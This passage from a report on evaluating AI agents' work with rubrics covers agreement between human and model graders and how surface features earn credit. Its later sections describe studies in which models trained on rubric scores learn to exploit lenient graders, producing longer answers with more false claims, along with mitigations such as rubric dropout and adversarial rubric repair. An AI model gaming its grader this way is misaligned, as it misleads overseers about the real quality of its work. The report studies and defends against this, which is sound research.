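These methods need enough tasks. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formulas are unreliable for small evaluations and favours Bayesian models that include the clusters. Hua and Lian had only eight tasks and warn that their 95% intervals may not contain the true value exactly 95% of the time. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one task at a time, which is an easy way to check whether the result depends on any one task. The 40 memos in the first example all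 came from one task, so they can't show how well the bankers would agree on a different one.

To compare two agents, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each task, then the standard error of the average difference. This removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others. If the two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the variance of the average difference is half what it would be if the scores were treated as independent.

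### Human agreement as a benchmark

A model grader's agreement with a banker is hard to interpret unless we know how often bankers agree with each other. If two careful bankers match on 85% of verdicts, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match either of them on 99%. A model that matches a banker about as often as another banker would may be a reasonable substitute for a second human grader. Lau and colleagues judge their model grader by this standard and describe its agreement with bankers as on par with agreement among bankers.

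Agreement rates for a model and for human graders are comparable only if both are measured against the same kind of verdict. Dücker and colleagues had two bankers judge each criterion and a senior reviewer settle disagreements and correct mistakes. Suppose each banker gets 8% of verdicts wrong, independently. The two will agree on 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, of verdicts. A model that makes independent errors at the same rate will also agree with either banker about 85% of the time, but it will match perfectly corrected verdicts 92% of the time. Comparing that 92% with the bankers' 85% would make the model look more accurate than the bankers, even though all three have the same error rate. A fairer test would also measure each banker's original verdicts against the corrected ones, although this slightly favours the bankers if the reviewer started from their work.

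A model grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may still make different kinds of mistakes. Zhu's model grader was wrong on under 5% of verdicts, but it passed 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and failed only 0.1% of those that were present. A team of bankers will probably include some lenient graders and some strict ones, whose leanings partly cancel out, whereas a single model applies the same leniency to every memo. Zhu therefore recommends reporting the rates of wrong passes and wrong fails separately.

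A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found two models that were highly consistent when they judged the same pairs of responses again, but strongly favoured the response in a particular position. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* adds that consistency across repeated runs supports conclusions only about the model and prompt tested.

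Human agreement can also be an easy standard to meet. If two bankers have a kappa of 0.3 on whether a memo's explanation of risk is "adequate", a model that reaches the same kappa hasn't shown that it can judge risk. The criterion probably needs rewriting. Even when agreement is high, the verdicts can be wrong, because bankers with the same training may overlook the same things, and a model that has learned from their verdicts may overlook them too.

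## How closely graders agree in practice

Two experienced bankers independently graded AI-made deliverables from 13 *BankerToolBench* tasks, using the tasks' own rubrics. Lau and colleagues report that the bankers agreed on 84.6% of the 1,356 criteria, with a kappa of 0.69. They disagreed on about 16 criteria per task. A third person then settled these disagreements to produce a consensus verdict on each criterion.

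Lau and colleagues report kappas from 0.69 to 0.82 for agreement between humans, but only the 0.69 compares the two bankers with each other. The other two, 0.72 and 0.82, compare each banker with a consensus that the banker's own verdicts helped form. The best estimate of how far two bankers agree when they share a rubric is therefore 0.69.

People disagree on fairly factual questions too. In *WorkWorlds*, which tests agents in a reconstructed pharmaceutical company, Hua and Lian had two coders check logs to decide whether an agent had read the evidence it needed. The coders agreed on 89.6% of 346 cases, with a kappa of 0.73.

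Agreement is lower when experts judge a whole deliverable. Bankers rated AI work without a rubric, on a scale from "unusable" to "sendable as-is". When one banker chose one of the better ratings, a second agreed well under half the time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found 70.8% agreement between experts who compared an AI's deliverable with a human professional's.

### Why 85% and 71% measure different things

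The two percentages don't show that the bankers agreed more closely than the *GDPval* experts. *GDPval* scores each comparison as 1 if the expert prefers the AI's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores, so an expert who prefers the AI's work and one who calls a tie are in 50% agreement. A grader who called every comparison a tie would therefore have at least 50% agreement with any other grader.

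A choice between two deliverables also combines many small judgments, and one of them can decide the result. Suppose memo A meets every criterion in the manufacturer rubric except the sensitivity table, and memo B meets every criterion except the one about the discount rate. The first banker gives A 21 points and B 19. The second banker agrees, except that they think A's recommendation doesn't follow from its valuation. That takes 5 points off A, so B wins by 19 to 16, even though the bankers agree on nine of the ten criteria.

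Conversely, graders can disagree about many details and still pick the same winner when one deliverable is much better. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on work by the weakest models, which experts could easily tell from the human's. In a blind comparison by Lau and colleagues, bankers' overall preferences matched the rubric scores in 97.8% of clear choices between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, whose scores were far apart. They matched in 75.9% of clear choices between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were close.

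Agreement on criteria also depends on what the rubric contains. Almost any two graders will agree on whether a memo includes a table, so a rubric with many such criteria will show a high percentage of agreement even if graders often disagree on the harder ones. Agreement figures are therefore most useful for comparing graders within the same study.

### Model graders and experts

The table gives four measurements of how often model graders match people.

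| Study | What each verdict covers | Sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | one criterion | 1,356 criteria from 13 banking tasks | 88.2% | 0.76 |
| Hua and Lian | one criterion | 240 verdicts on pharmaceutical work | 93.8% | 0.85 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | one criterion | 200 verdicts on software work | not given | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | a choice between two deliverables | comparisons from 208 tasks | 65.7% | not given |

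Lau and colleagues' model grader matched the consensus on 88.2% of criteria, compared with 90.9% and 85.8% for the two bankers, so it was about as accurate as a single banker on this sample.

Its mistakes lean towards leniency, however. The model passed 18.6% of the criteria that the consensus marked as unmet, and failed only 6.7% of those marked as met. Overall it passed about 61% of the criteria, compared with about 57% for the consensus. The problem was much worse for some kinds of criteria than for others:

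| Category | Agreement with the consensus | Unmet criteria that the model passed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Correctness | 91.5% | 13.2% |
| Client Readiness & Presentation | 90.0% | 14.4% |
| Internal Consistency | 84.9% | 22.7% |
| Transparency & Auditability | 84.4% | 20.3% |
| Instruction Following | 83.5% | 39.6% |

So an agent that leaves out something the manager asked for has a fair chance of getting credit for it anyway. The sample had only 11 criteria in the sixth category, Risk & Compliance, which is too few to judge.

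The *WorkWorlds* grader did best, with 15 disagreements in 240 verdicts. Each criterion in that benchmark is linked to specific evidence in the company's files, so a grader has less to interpret. The experts were also rechecking verdicts the model had already given, and if they could see those verdicts, they may have been more likely to agree with them than if they had graded independently. Agreement was similar whether the agents had worked from all the employee's files (92.5% or 95.0%, depending on the condition) or from an expert's selection. This matters because a grader that made more mistakes in one condition could have created a false difference between the two.

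In *GDPval*, the experts' agreement rate of 70.8% was about 21 points above the roughly 50% expected by chance, and the model grader's 65.7% was about 16 points above it. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend expert grading and offer the model grader as a cheaper, experimental option. These figures come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In *GDPval*'s updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of its comparisons with professionals, and graders may agree at a different rate on such strong work.

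For *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models with human graders on the same 200 verdicts. Kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, and they chose Opus 4.5 as their grader. If passes and fails were about equally common, the gap between the top two is about four verdicts, so another sample could easily have reversed their order.

### Models compared with one another

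Raghavendra and colleagues also had three newer models grade the same software work, on 1,306 criteria. Kappa was 0.84 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 0.75 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 0.74 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If each model passes half the criteria, a kappa of 0.74 means the two models disagree on about 13% of them.

Verdicts vary far less between runs of a single model than between different graders. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about software five times each, all five verdicts matched on 99.2% of the 510 criteria, with an average kappa of 0.98. Rerunning a grader can therefore reveal unstable verdicts, but not how it differs from other graders.

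### What raises agreement

The easiest way to raise agreement is to ask for a simpler verdict. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three model graders with nine people who graded 303 reports from three AI research agents against 2,593 criteria. The original scale had three levels: satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied. Merging the lower two raised agreement between models and people, measured by macro-F1, from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76.

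Part of that gain arises because chance agreement is higher with fewer levels. If the verdicts were equally common, a grader guessing at random would get a macro-F1 of 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. The best result covers 35% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement with three levels and 52% with two, so the two-level scale still does better, but by a smaller margin than in the raw scores. Using the simpler scale also lost little information in this case, because the three agents ranked in the same order on both scales, with similar gaps.

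A coarse scale is less suitable when the grader has to compare two pieces of work. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had a model score AI-made lessons, such as narrated animations, and compared the results with 275 choices by human experts. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised agreement from 46.5% to 52.0%. The three-point scale produced many more ties, while the experts usually had a preference. A sensible compromise for the memo would be to keep each criterion as yes or no and rank by the weighted total.

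Sharma and colleagues also tested adding short bracketed examples to criteria, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. This raised macro-F1 on the two-level scale by 0.01 to 0.03. However, a grader may treat the examples as a list of requirements. To avoid this, *SWE Atlas* instructs the grading model that any one of the examples after a phrase like "such as" is enough.

When a model rewrote the criteria at greater length, macro-F1 fell by about 0.2, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. Sharma and colleagues think the rewriting shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis. Each added qualification gives the grader another possible reason to fail the work. For example, "The memo names the source of its discount rate" could become "The memo clearly identifies an authoritative, current source for its discount rate and explains its relevance". A memo that only cites the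 firm's own guidance would pass the first version but might fail the second.

*LH-Bench* offers the most direct comparison of rubrics by different authors. In one part, agents turn design files into working web pages. Three model graders from different companies scored how the agents went about the work in 92 runs, on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored each run twice, once with eight criteria written by a model and once with four written by experienced front-end engineers.

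| Pair of graders | Weighted kappa, eight model-written criteria | Weighted kappa, four expert-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Gupta and Chandwani credit the improvement to the engineers' expertise. But the number of criteria also halved, and the engineers tied theirs to events a grader could find in the log, such as the agent creating a file of shared colours and fonts before building any components. A model given the same instruction might have written equally clear criteria. The gain also came entirely from pairs that included Gemini, while agreement between Claude and GPT hardly changed.

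The results for the individual expert criteria suggest that graders agree more when a criterion refers to an observable event. Kappa was 0.67 for whether the agent had checked its build, which leaves a clear trace in the log, but only 0.34 for the quality of the component architecture, which takes more judgment.

Dropping difficult criteria is another way to raise agreement. Before measuring anything, Raghavendra and colleagues removed any criterion that at least two of three experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This is good practice because ambiguous criteria add noise to every score, but it can also remove criteria for the qualities that experts care about and find hardest to put into words. If the bankers can't agree on whether a memo explains the manufacturer's risks well, deleting that criterion will improve their kappa, but the rubric will no longer grade how well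 the memo explains those risks.

A more expensive grader may not help much. Lau and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a small model that cost about $0.50 per task. Gemini 3 Pro cost $2.03 and agreed with the consensus slightly less often than Flash (86.5%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $2.72 and agreed slightly more often (89.5%). Access to the files seems more important. Their grader can open a spreadsheet and inspect its formulas. A grader that receives only the displayed values can't check whether a figure comes from a formula or was pasted in.

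### Would two experts write the same rubric?

The graders in each of these comparisons used the same rubric, so the results don't show how much grades would vary if a different expert had written it. Few studies have measured this.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) tested it on a small scale in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*. Their benchmark, BusinessCaseBench, contains 615 questions from business-school cases, with rubrics that a model derives from the instructors' solutions. To check the rubrics, three people with experience of grading business-school work each graded AI answers to the same ten assignments. For each assignment, they read the case and the instructor's solution and wrote their own list of criteria before seeing the AI's answer.

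The lists had 10.7 criteria on average, and two people's lists for the same question typically differed in length by three to four criteria. Ten assignments with three graders each give 30 pairs of scores. In 14 of those pairs (46.7%), the two scores were within 10 percentage points. One answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%.

Some of this spread would exist even with a shared rubric, because short rubrics produce noisy totals. Suppose two graders share a list of 11 equally weighted criteria and disagree as often as the two bankers did, with each disagreement independent and equally likely to go either way. Their totals would fall within 10 points of each other about 77% of the time. The observed figure was 47%, which suggests that writing separate rubrics added a good deal of disagreement. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because there were only 30 pairs and the assumed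 disagreement rate comes from banking. The three graders also all had the instructor's solution, and experts without one would probably differ more.

After grading, the same people saw the automatically generated rubric and rated it acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. In 96% of comparisons with their own rubric, they judged the two either well aligned or different but still valid. So an expert may sincerely approve a rubric even after writing one that gives the same work a very different score. Likewise, the four bankers' approval of each *BankerToolBench* rubric doesn't show that rubrics they wrote themselves would give similar scores.

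Patel and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with the human ones. The two were within 10 points of each other in 40% of cases, close to the 46.7% for pairs of people, and their correlation was 0.54. The automatic scores averaged 6.4 points higher. The researchers reasonably conclude that the automatic scores can track progress across models but may not match any one person's grade. This level of agreement offers little reassurance to a firm deciding whether to use a particular memo, because people themselves differ so widely.

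### When graders agree on the wrong verdict

The *BankerToolBench* figures allow a rough estimate of how often two experts make the same mistake. The bankers disagreed with each other on 15.4% of criteria, and on each of those exactly one of them must have differed from the consensus. One banker differed from the consensus on 9.1% of criteria and the other on 14.2%, a total of 23.3%. If the percentages all cover the same criteria, the extra 7.9 points must come from criteria on which both bankers differed from the consensus. Each of those is counted twice, so they make up about 4% of criteria.

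So on about 4% of the criteria, the two bankers agreed but the final verdict went against them. That is roughly one in 21 of their shared verdicts. The figure includes only mistakes that someone noticed.

Model graders can agree with one another and still disagree with an expert. In the web-page part of *LH-Bench*, the three model graders scored how the agents worked, with an average kappa of 0.60 between them. A human expert judged the finished pages, and the kappa between the expert's judgments and the models' scores on individual runs was 0.06. This is partly understandable, since an agent can work well and still produce a bad page. But a model grader that scored screenshots of the finished pages had a kappa of only 0.08 with the expert. Only one expert took part, so some of the gap may be personal taste. The expert and the models did agree on which of the three agents was weakest overall.

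A bias towards a grader's own model family would be more damaging, because it would favour one competitor in every task. The *GDPval* grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, agreed less with the experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The difficulty of judging strong work can't fully explain this, because the grader's agreement with the experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect the result to earlier evidence that models often prefer their own responses. However, lower agreement alone doesn't show that the grader's mistakes favoured OpenAI.

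GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first when it graded *K-Bench*, but last of three when it graded the *WorkWorlds* runs. By its own grading, it met 59.7% of the *WorkWorlds* criteria when working from all the employee's files, compared with 65.3% for Grok 4.6 and 79.5% for Claude Opus 5. It may still have given itself a few undeserved passes. A separate agreement figure for each agent would show whether it did.

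In the cleanest test, Patel and colleagues had three smaller models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, grade answers to all 615 questions from a larger model from each company. The three graders ranked the larger models in the same order, with almost the same relative gaps between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by only 1.2 points in the main results, so if the OpenAI grader had even a modest bias toward OpenAI models, it would probably have ranked GPT-5.4 above Claude Sonnet 4.6.

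However, the three graders produced the same ranking on only 35% of individual questions, so the consistent overall ranking is little help to a manager deciding whether to approve a single memo.

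## How surface features earn credit

A polished memo can score well without being good, either because the grader makes a mistake or because the rubric leaves something out. A grader can pass "The memo names the source behind its discount rate" because the memo discusses discount rates fluently, even though it names no source. Even if every verdict is right, a 60-page memo can earn full marks for a sound value, a sourced rate and a sensitivity table while making a dozen false statements about the manufacturer's competitors that no criterion covers. A better grader would catch the missing source but would still give the 60-page memo full marks.

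### Human graders and good prose

Graders give credit for things that are missing from the work even when they use a rubric. In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) asked education and business students, many of them working teachers, to grade one of two essays on economic globalisation. One essay was fluent but didn't properly answer the question and cited no sources. The other answered every part and cited sources, but the researchers had added 20 errors of grammar, spelling and structure. Each student graded the same essay twice, first without a rubric and then with one. The table shows the average scores with the rubric.

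| Part of the rubric | Fluent essay that missed the question | Correct essay with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Organization and clarity (25 points) | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| Synthesis of the argument (25) | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Answering the question (25) | 18.2 | 16.1 |
| Sources (15) | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Writing mechanics (10) | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Total (100) | 68.2 | 58.8 |

The fluent essay scored 9.4 points higher, and only 2.5 of those points came from mechanics. Another 4.5 came from the two content categories, where it should have scored lower. It also earned more than half the points for sources even though it cited none, which a grader could have checked in a minute. This looks like the halo effect, which is why some AI evaluators judge each criterion separately.

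The rubric didn't help graders favour the correct essay over the fluent one. Business students scored the correct essay about 5 points higher without the rubric, but scored the two almost equally with it. Education students favoured the fluent essay by about 7 points without the rubric and 9 with it. Scores for the same essay also varied more with the rubric. However, the graders weren't trained to use it, and some found it too broad. The paper also reports inconsistent sample sizes, so the exact averages are somewhat uncertain.

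Rezaei and Lovorn point out that they deliberately made fluency and correctness conflict, whereas students who write well usually know the subject too. That link is weaker for AI models, which can write just as smoothly when they are wrong. Trusting good prose may therefore do more harm when grading an agent's memo than a student's work.

### How a model learns to exploit its grader

Training a model on rubric scores tests the grader severely, because the model keeps producing more of whatever the grader passes. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers per question, a model grader scored them, and the training adjusted the model towards the highest-scoring answers.

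The researchers ran the training twice for each subject, changing only the grader. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded answers to 300 test questions per subject but did not influence the training. On the original model's answers, the weak grader matched the panel's majority verdict on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader matched it on 92% in both subjects.

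To find out how much of the improvement was real, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

1. Every 25 training steps, list the criteria that the training grader now passes but did not pass at the previous check.
2. Count a new pass as wrong if all three panel models fail the criterion.
3. Divide the total weight of the wrong passes by the total weight of all the new passes.

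For example, if the new passes are worth 20 points and the panel rejects passes worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%. The rate covers only new passes, so it reflects what the model learned in the latest training. Requiring all three panel models to agree makes the estimate conservative.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also rose by about 25 percentage points in larger versions of the model trained on the medical questions with the weak grader, so the problem wasn't limited to the smallest version.

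The panel's score for the weak-grader medical run peaked at 0.38 around step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training grader's score kept climbing. This suggests that the answers got worse, which the rising rate alone doesn't prove, because the rate would also rise if the model ran out of real improvements. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the same run rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. The strong-grader run reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

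### Three kinds of grading error

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong passes. Mahmoud and colleagues had one AI model explain why the grader made each error and another sort the explanations into types. The memo examples in the table are illustrative.

| Error | Share | What the grader does | Example for the valuation memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | passes the criterion when the work meets only some of its requirements | the criterion asks for the discount rate and its source, and the memo gives only the rate |
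| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | infers a claim the work never makes, or overlooks a missing reason | the criterion asks why 9% suits this manufacturer, and the memo uses 9% without explaining it |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | accepts a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim | the criterion asks how the pension liabilities affect the price, and the memo describes the pension plan |

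The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of both graders' totals. These shares also barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect general difficulties in applying rubrics rather than weaknesses specific to one model.

Rubric authors can prevent some wrong passes. About a third of the wrong passes involved a criterion that joined two requirements when the answer met only one. If the author splits such a criterion, as the *Rubricon* style guide requires, the grader has to judge the missing part separately. Loose matching is harder to prevent by rewriting criteria, because even a precise criterion depends on the grader checking for the exact claim.

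### When a higher-scoring answer is worse

Even when the grader is accurate, training against a rubric can produce answers that judges consider worse overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model's answers on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without seeing it. Excluding ties, both methods gave a majority verdict on 432 questions. On 304 of these (70%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

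The judges who did not see the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers covered more material, but they had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more errors and digressions. The original model also did better in the other three runs. With a strong grader instead of a weak one, the overall decline was less than half as large in medicine and about a fifth as large in science.

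### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the rubrics mostly listed things to include. Work meets a presence-based criterion by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and an absence-based criterion by avoiding something, such as a false claim or a fabricated detail. Criteria that require the grader to check whether statements are true also count as absence-based. An AI model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Presence-based criteria held 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria held 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

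A rubric author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might say. Of the five criteria in the manufacturer rubric, only the one requiring the recommendation to fit the valuation arguably checks for the absence of an error, because it rules out a contradiction. The other four hold 19 of the 24 points, or 79%.

During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The gains were largest where the required content was easiest to add. Success rates rose from 25.6% to 60.4% for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, but only from 21.1% to 33.7% for criteria requiring a particular factual statement.

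Those factual criteria held about half of the total weight, so presence-based criteria are not necessarily superficial. For example, "The memo's estimate lies between $420 million and $480 million" is presence-based, and meeting it takes real work. But such a criterion can't lower the score when the memo makes a false statement elsewhere.

This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational. Many things changed together during training, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a comparison model on rubrics with more absence-based criteria. When they compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Absence-based criteria had no such link with length.

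The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with presence-based success (−0.01). So the model may have made more errors mainly because it made more claims, like the pupils whose ambitious essays on the Battle of Hastings contained more mistakes. The result also depended on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. Some readers would accept a few extra errors in return for much more useful information, although a patient asking about medication probably shouldn't.

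AI models generated the rubrics used for training, and experts might have left fewer gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, but they did not train a model on those criteria. Completeness again rose (by 0.84 points), while correctness fell by 0.42, concision by 1.38 and relevance by 0.27. Safety did not fall this time, and the overall rating dropped by only 0.24. Presence-based criteria held 76.1% of the weight on HealthBench, so a smaller drop would be expected if the proposed cause is right, though the two sets of rubrics also differ in other ways.

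The judges were also all AI models. On individual criteria, the panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as closely as experts agree with one another in similar studies. But no experts compared whole answers, so the preference for the original model might partly reflect biases the three judges share.

### Does the list or the sum cause the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the essential point by earning points on easy criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on medical rubrics from the same collection. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

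When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

The researchers also tested the reward without training a model, by editing the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the score changed.

| Edit | Average change in score |
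|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 points |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | about +1 point |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 points |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 points |

Deleting the key advice lowered the score by about as much as rewording raised it. An answer could therefore lose its main recommendation, add one technical term and score more than 6 points higher than before.

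To isolate the effect of summing criteria, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but grouped related ones, giving credit only when an answer met all the criteria in a group. After training with this reward, the model scored 34.9 on the physicians' decision criteria instead of 26.0, recovering about a third of the loss from the untrained model's 54.1. A limit that made answers 42% shorter raised the score only to 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. The full method rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score.

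Adding up credits therefore explains part of the problem in medicine but less of it in science, where regrouping alone recovered at most 3.2 points. In writing tasks, training with the ordinary sum improved the results. The two explanations overlap, because many of the easy credits come from presence-based criteria. For the valuation memo, capping the score when the value is wrong would stop a sensitivity table from making up for the error, but it wouldn't penalise false statements that no criterion covers.

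*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also gives a reason to be careful with verdicts made without a rubric. In medicine, both of its AI judges preferred the untrained model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in about 90%, so a conclusion based on only one judge would have depended on which one was used.

### Adding criteria about what to avoid

If the rubrics contain too few absence-based criteria, the natural remedy is to add more or give them more weight. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried both, using the same small model and medical rubrics as Mahmoud and colleagues. They added two general criteria to every rubric: that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. In a separate run, they had an AI model raise the weights of the existing absence-based criteria. They also tested a new reward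 that checks an answer sentence by sentence.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Sentences both necessary and true | Preferred to the untrained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Absence-based criteria given more weight | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
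| Every sentence checked | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two added criteria achieved very little. One likely reason is that the rubrics in this collection average about 26 criteria, so two more have little effect on the total. Also, an answer fails "every claim is correct" whether it contains one false claim or ten, so a model that cuts its errors from ten to five gets no reward for it.

Checking each sentence solves this, because removing any false or useless sentence raises the score. The method works as follows:

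1. A model splits the answer into sentences.
2. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which the grader divides equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter.
3. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for that answer.
4. The grader separately decides whether each sentence is true.

P, the precision, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and true. With R as the ordinary rubric score, the reward is

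F = 2PR / (P + R)

A memo that meets every criterion (R = 1), but in which only a quarter of the sentences are both necessary and true (P = 0.25), gets 0.40. A memo with 0.8 on both measures gets 0.80. Unlike a simple average, this formula gives a low result whenever either measure is low. When Ryu and colleagues trained with a simple average instead, precision rose slightly and the rubric score fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

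The drawback is that a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric didn't mention the manufacturer's pension liabilities, a perceptive remark about them would count as padding and could lower the result, though it wouldn't affect an ordinary rubric score. The method therefore suits rubrics that cover nearly everything a good answer might contain.

When the reward was a grader's verdict on which of two answers was better, overall preference was almost as high (65.4%), but the rubric score rose only to 27.5%.

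The preference figures depend heavily on the judge's instructions. For one variant of the sentence-level reward, the trained model won 20.7% of comparisons under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under another team's. The main sentence-level method won 68.0% and 84.8% respectively, so the evidence that it helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular win rate.

### Dropping criteria at random

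A trick is most useful to a model in training if it earns credit every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, so tricks earn credit less reliably. For the valuation memo, the sensitivity table might go unscored in one step and the formatting in the next. All the answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria so that their scores are comparable. The researchers evaluate the model with the full rubric.

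Researchers trained models of three sizes with a weaker grader and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger one, using separate sets of questions and rubrics. Without dropout, which removes about half the criteria, the largest model's score on medical questions rose to 72% from the weaker grader, while its score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% and then declined. The table gives the stronger grader's scores for the largest model with and without dropout.

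| Subject | Best score, no dropout | Late average, no dropout | Best score, with dropout | Late average, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 28.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 50.4% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the science runs, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best in the medical runs, while removing 60% did slightly worse than removing none. Each setting had only one run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

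Near-duplicate criteria make dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria require the same thing and each independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Dropping the three as a block raises that to 50%, and this improved the results further.

In both subjects, stopping near the peak without dropout would have given a better score than training on with it. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the cheap grader's score is still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a signal that needs no second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate

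Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

where p is the probability that the model itself assigns to the answer, and the logarithms are averaged per token (a word or part of a word). As Δ rises towards zero, the model is learning to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score.

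These methods mainly address a model exploiting its grader. The stronger grader in the dropout experiments also used a rubric, so its scores don't show whether readers would prefer the answers overall.

### Repairing the rubric before use

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps before any training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, has AI models attack a rubric and then repair it:

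1. An attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A grader confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The system accepts the revision if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria have survived.

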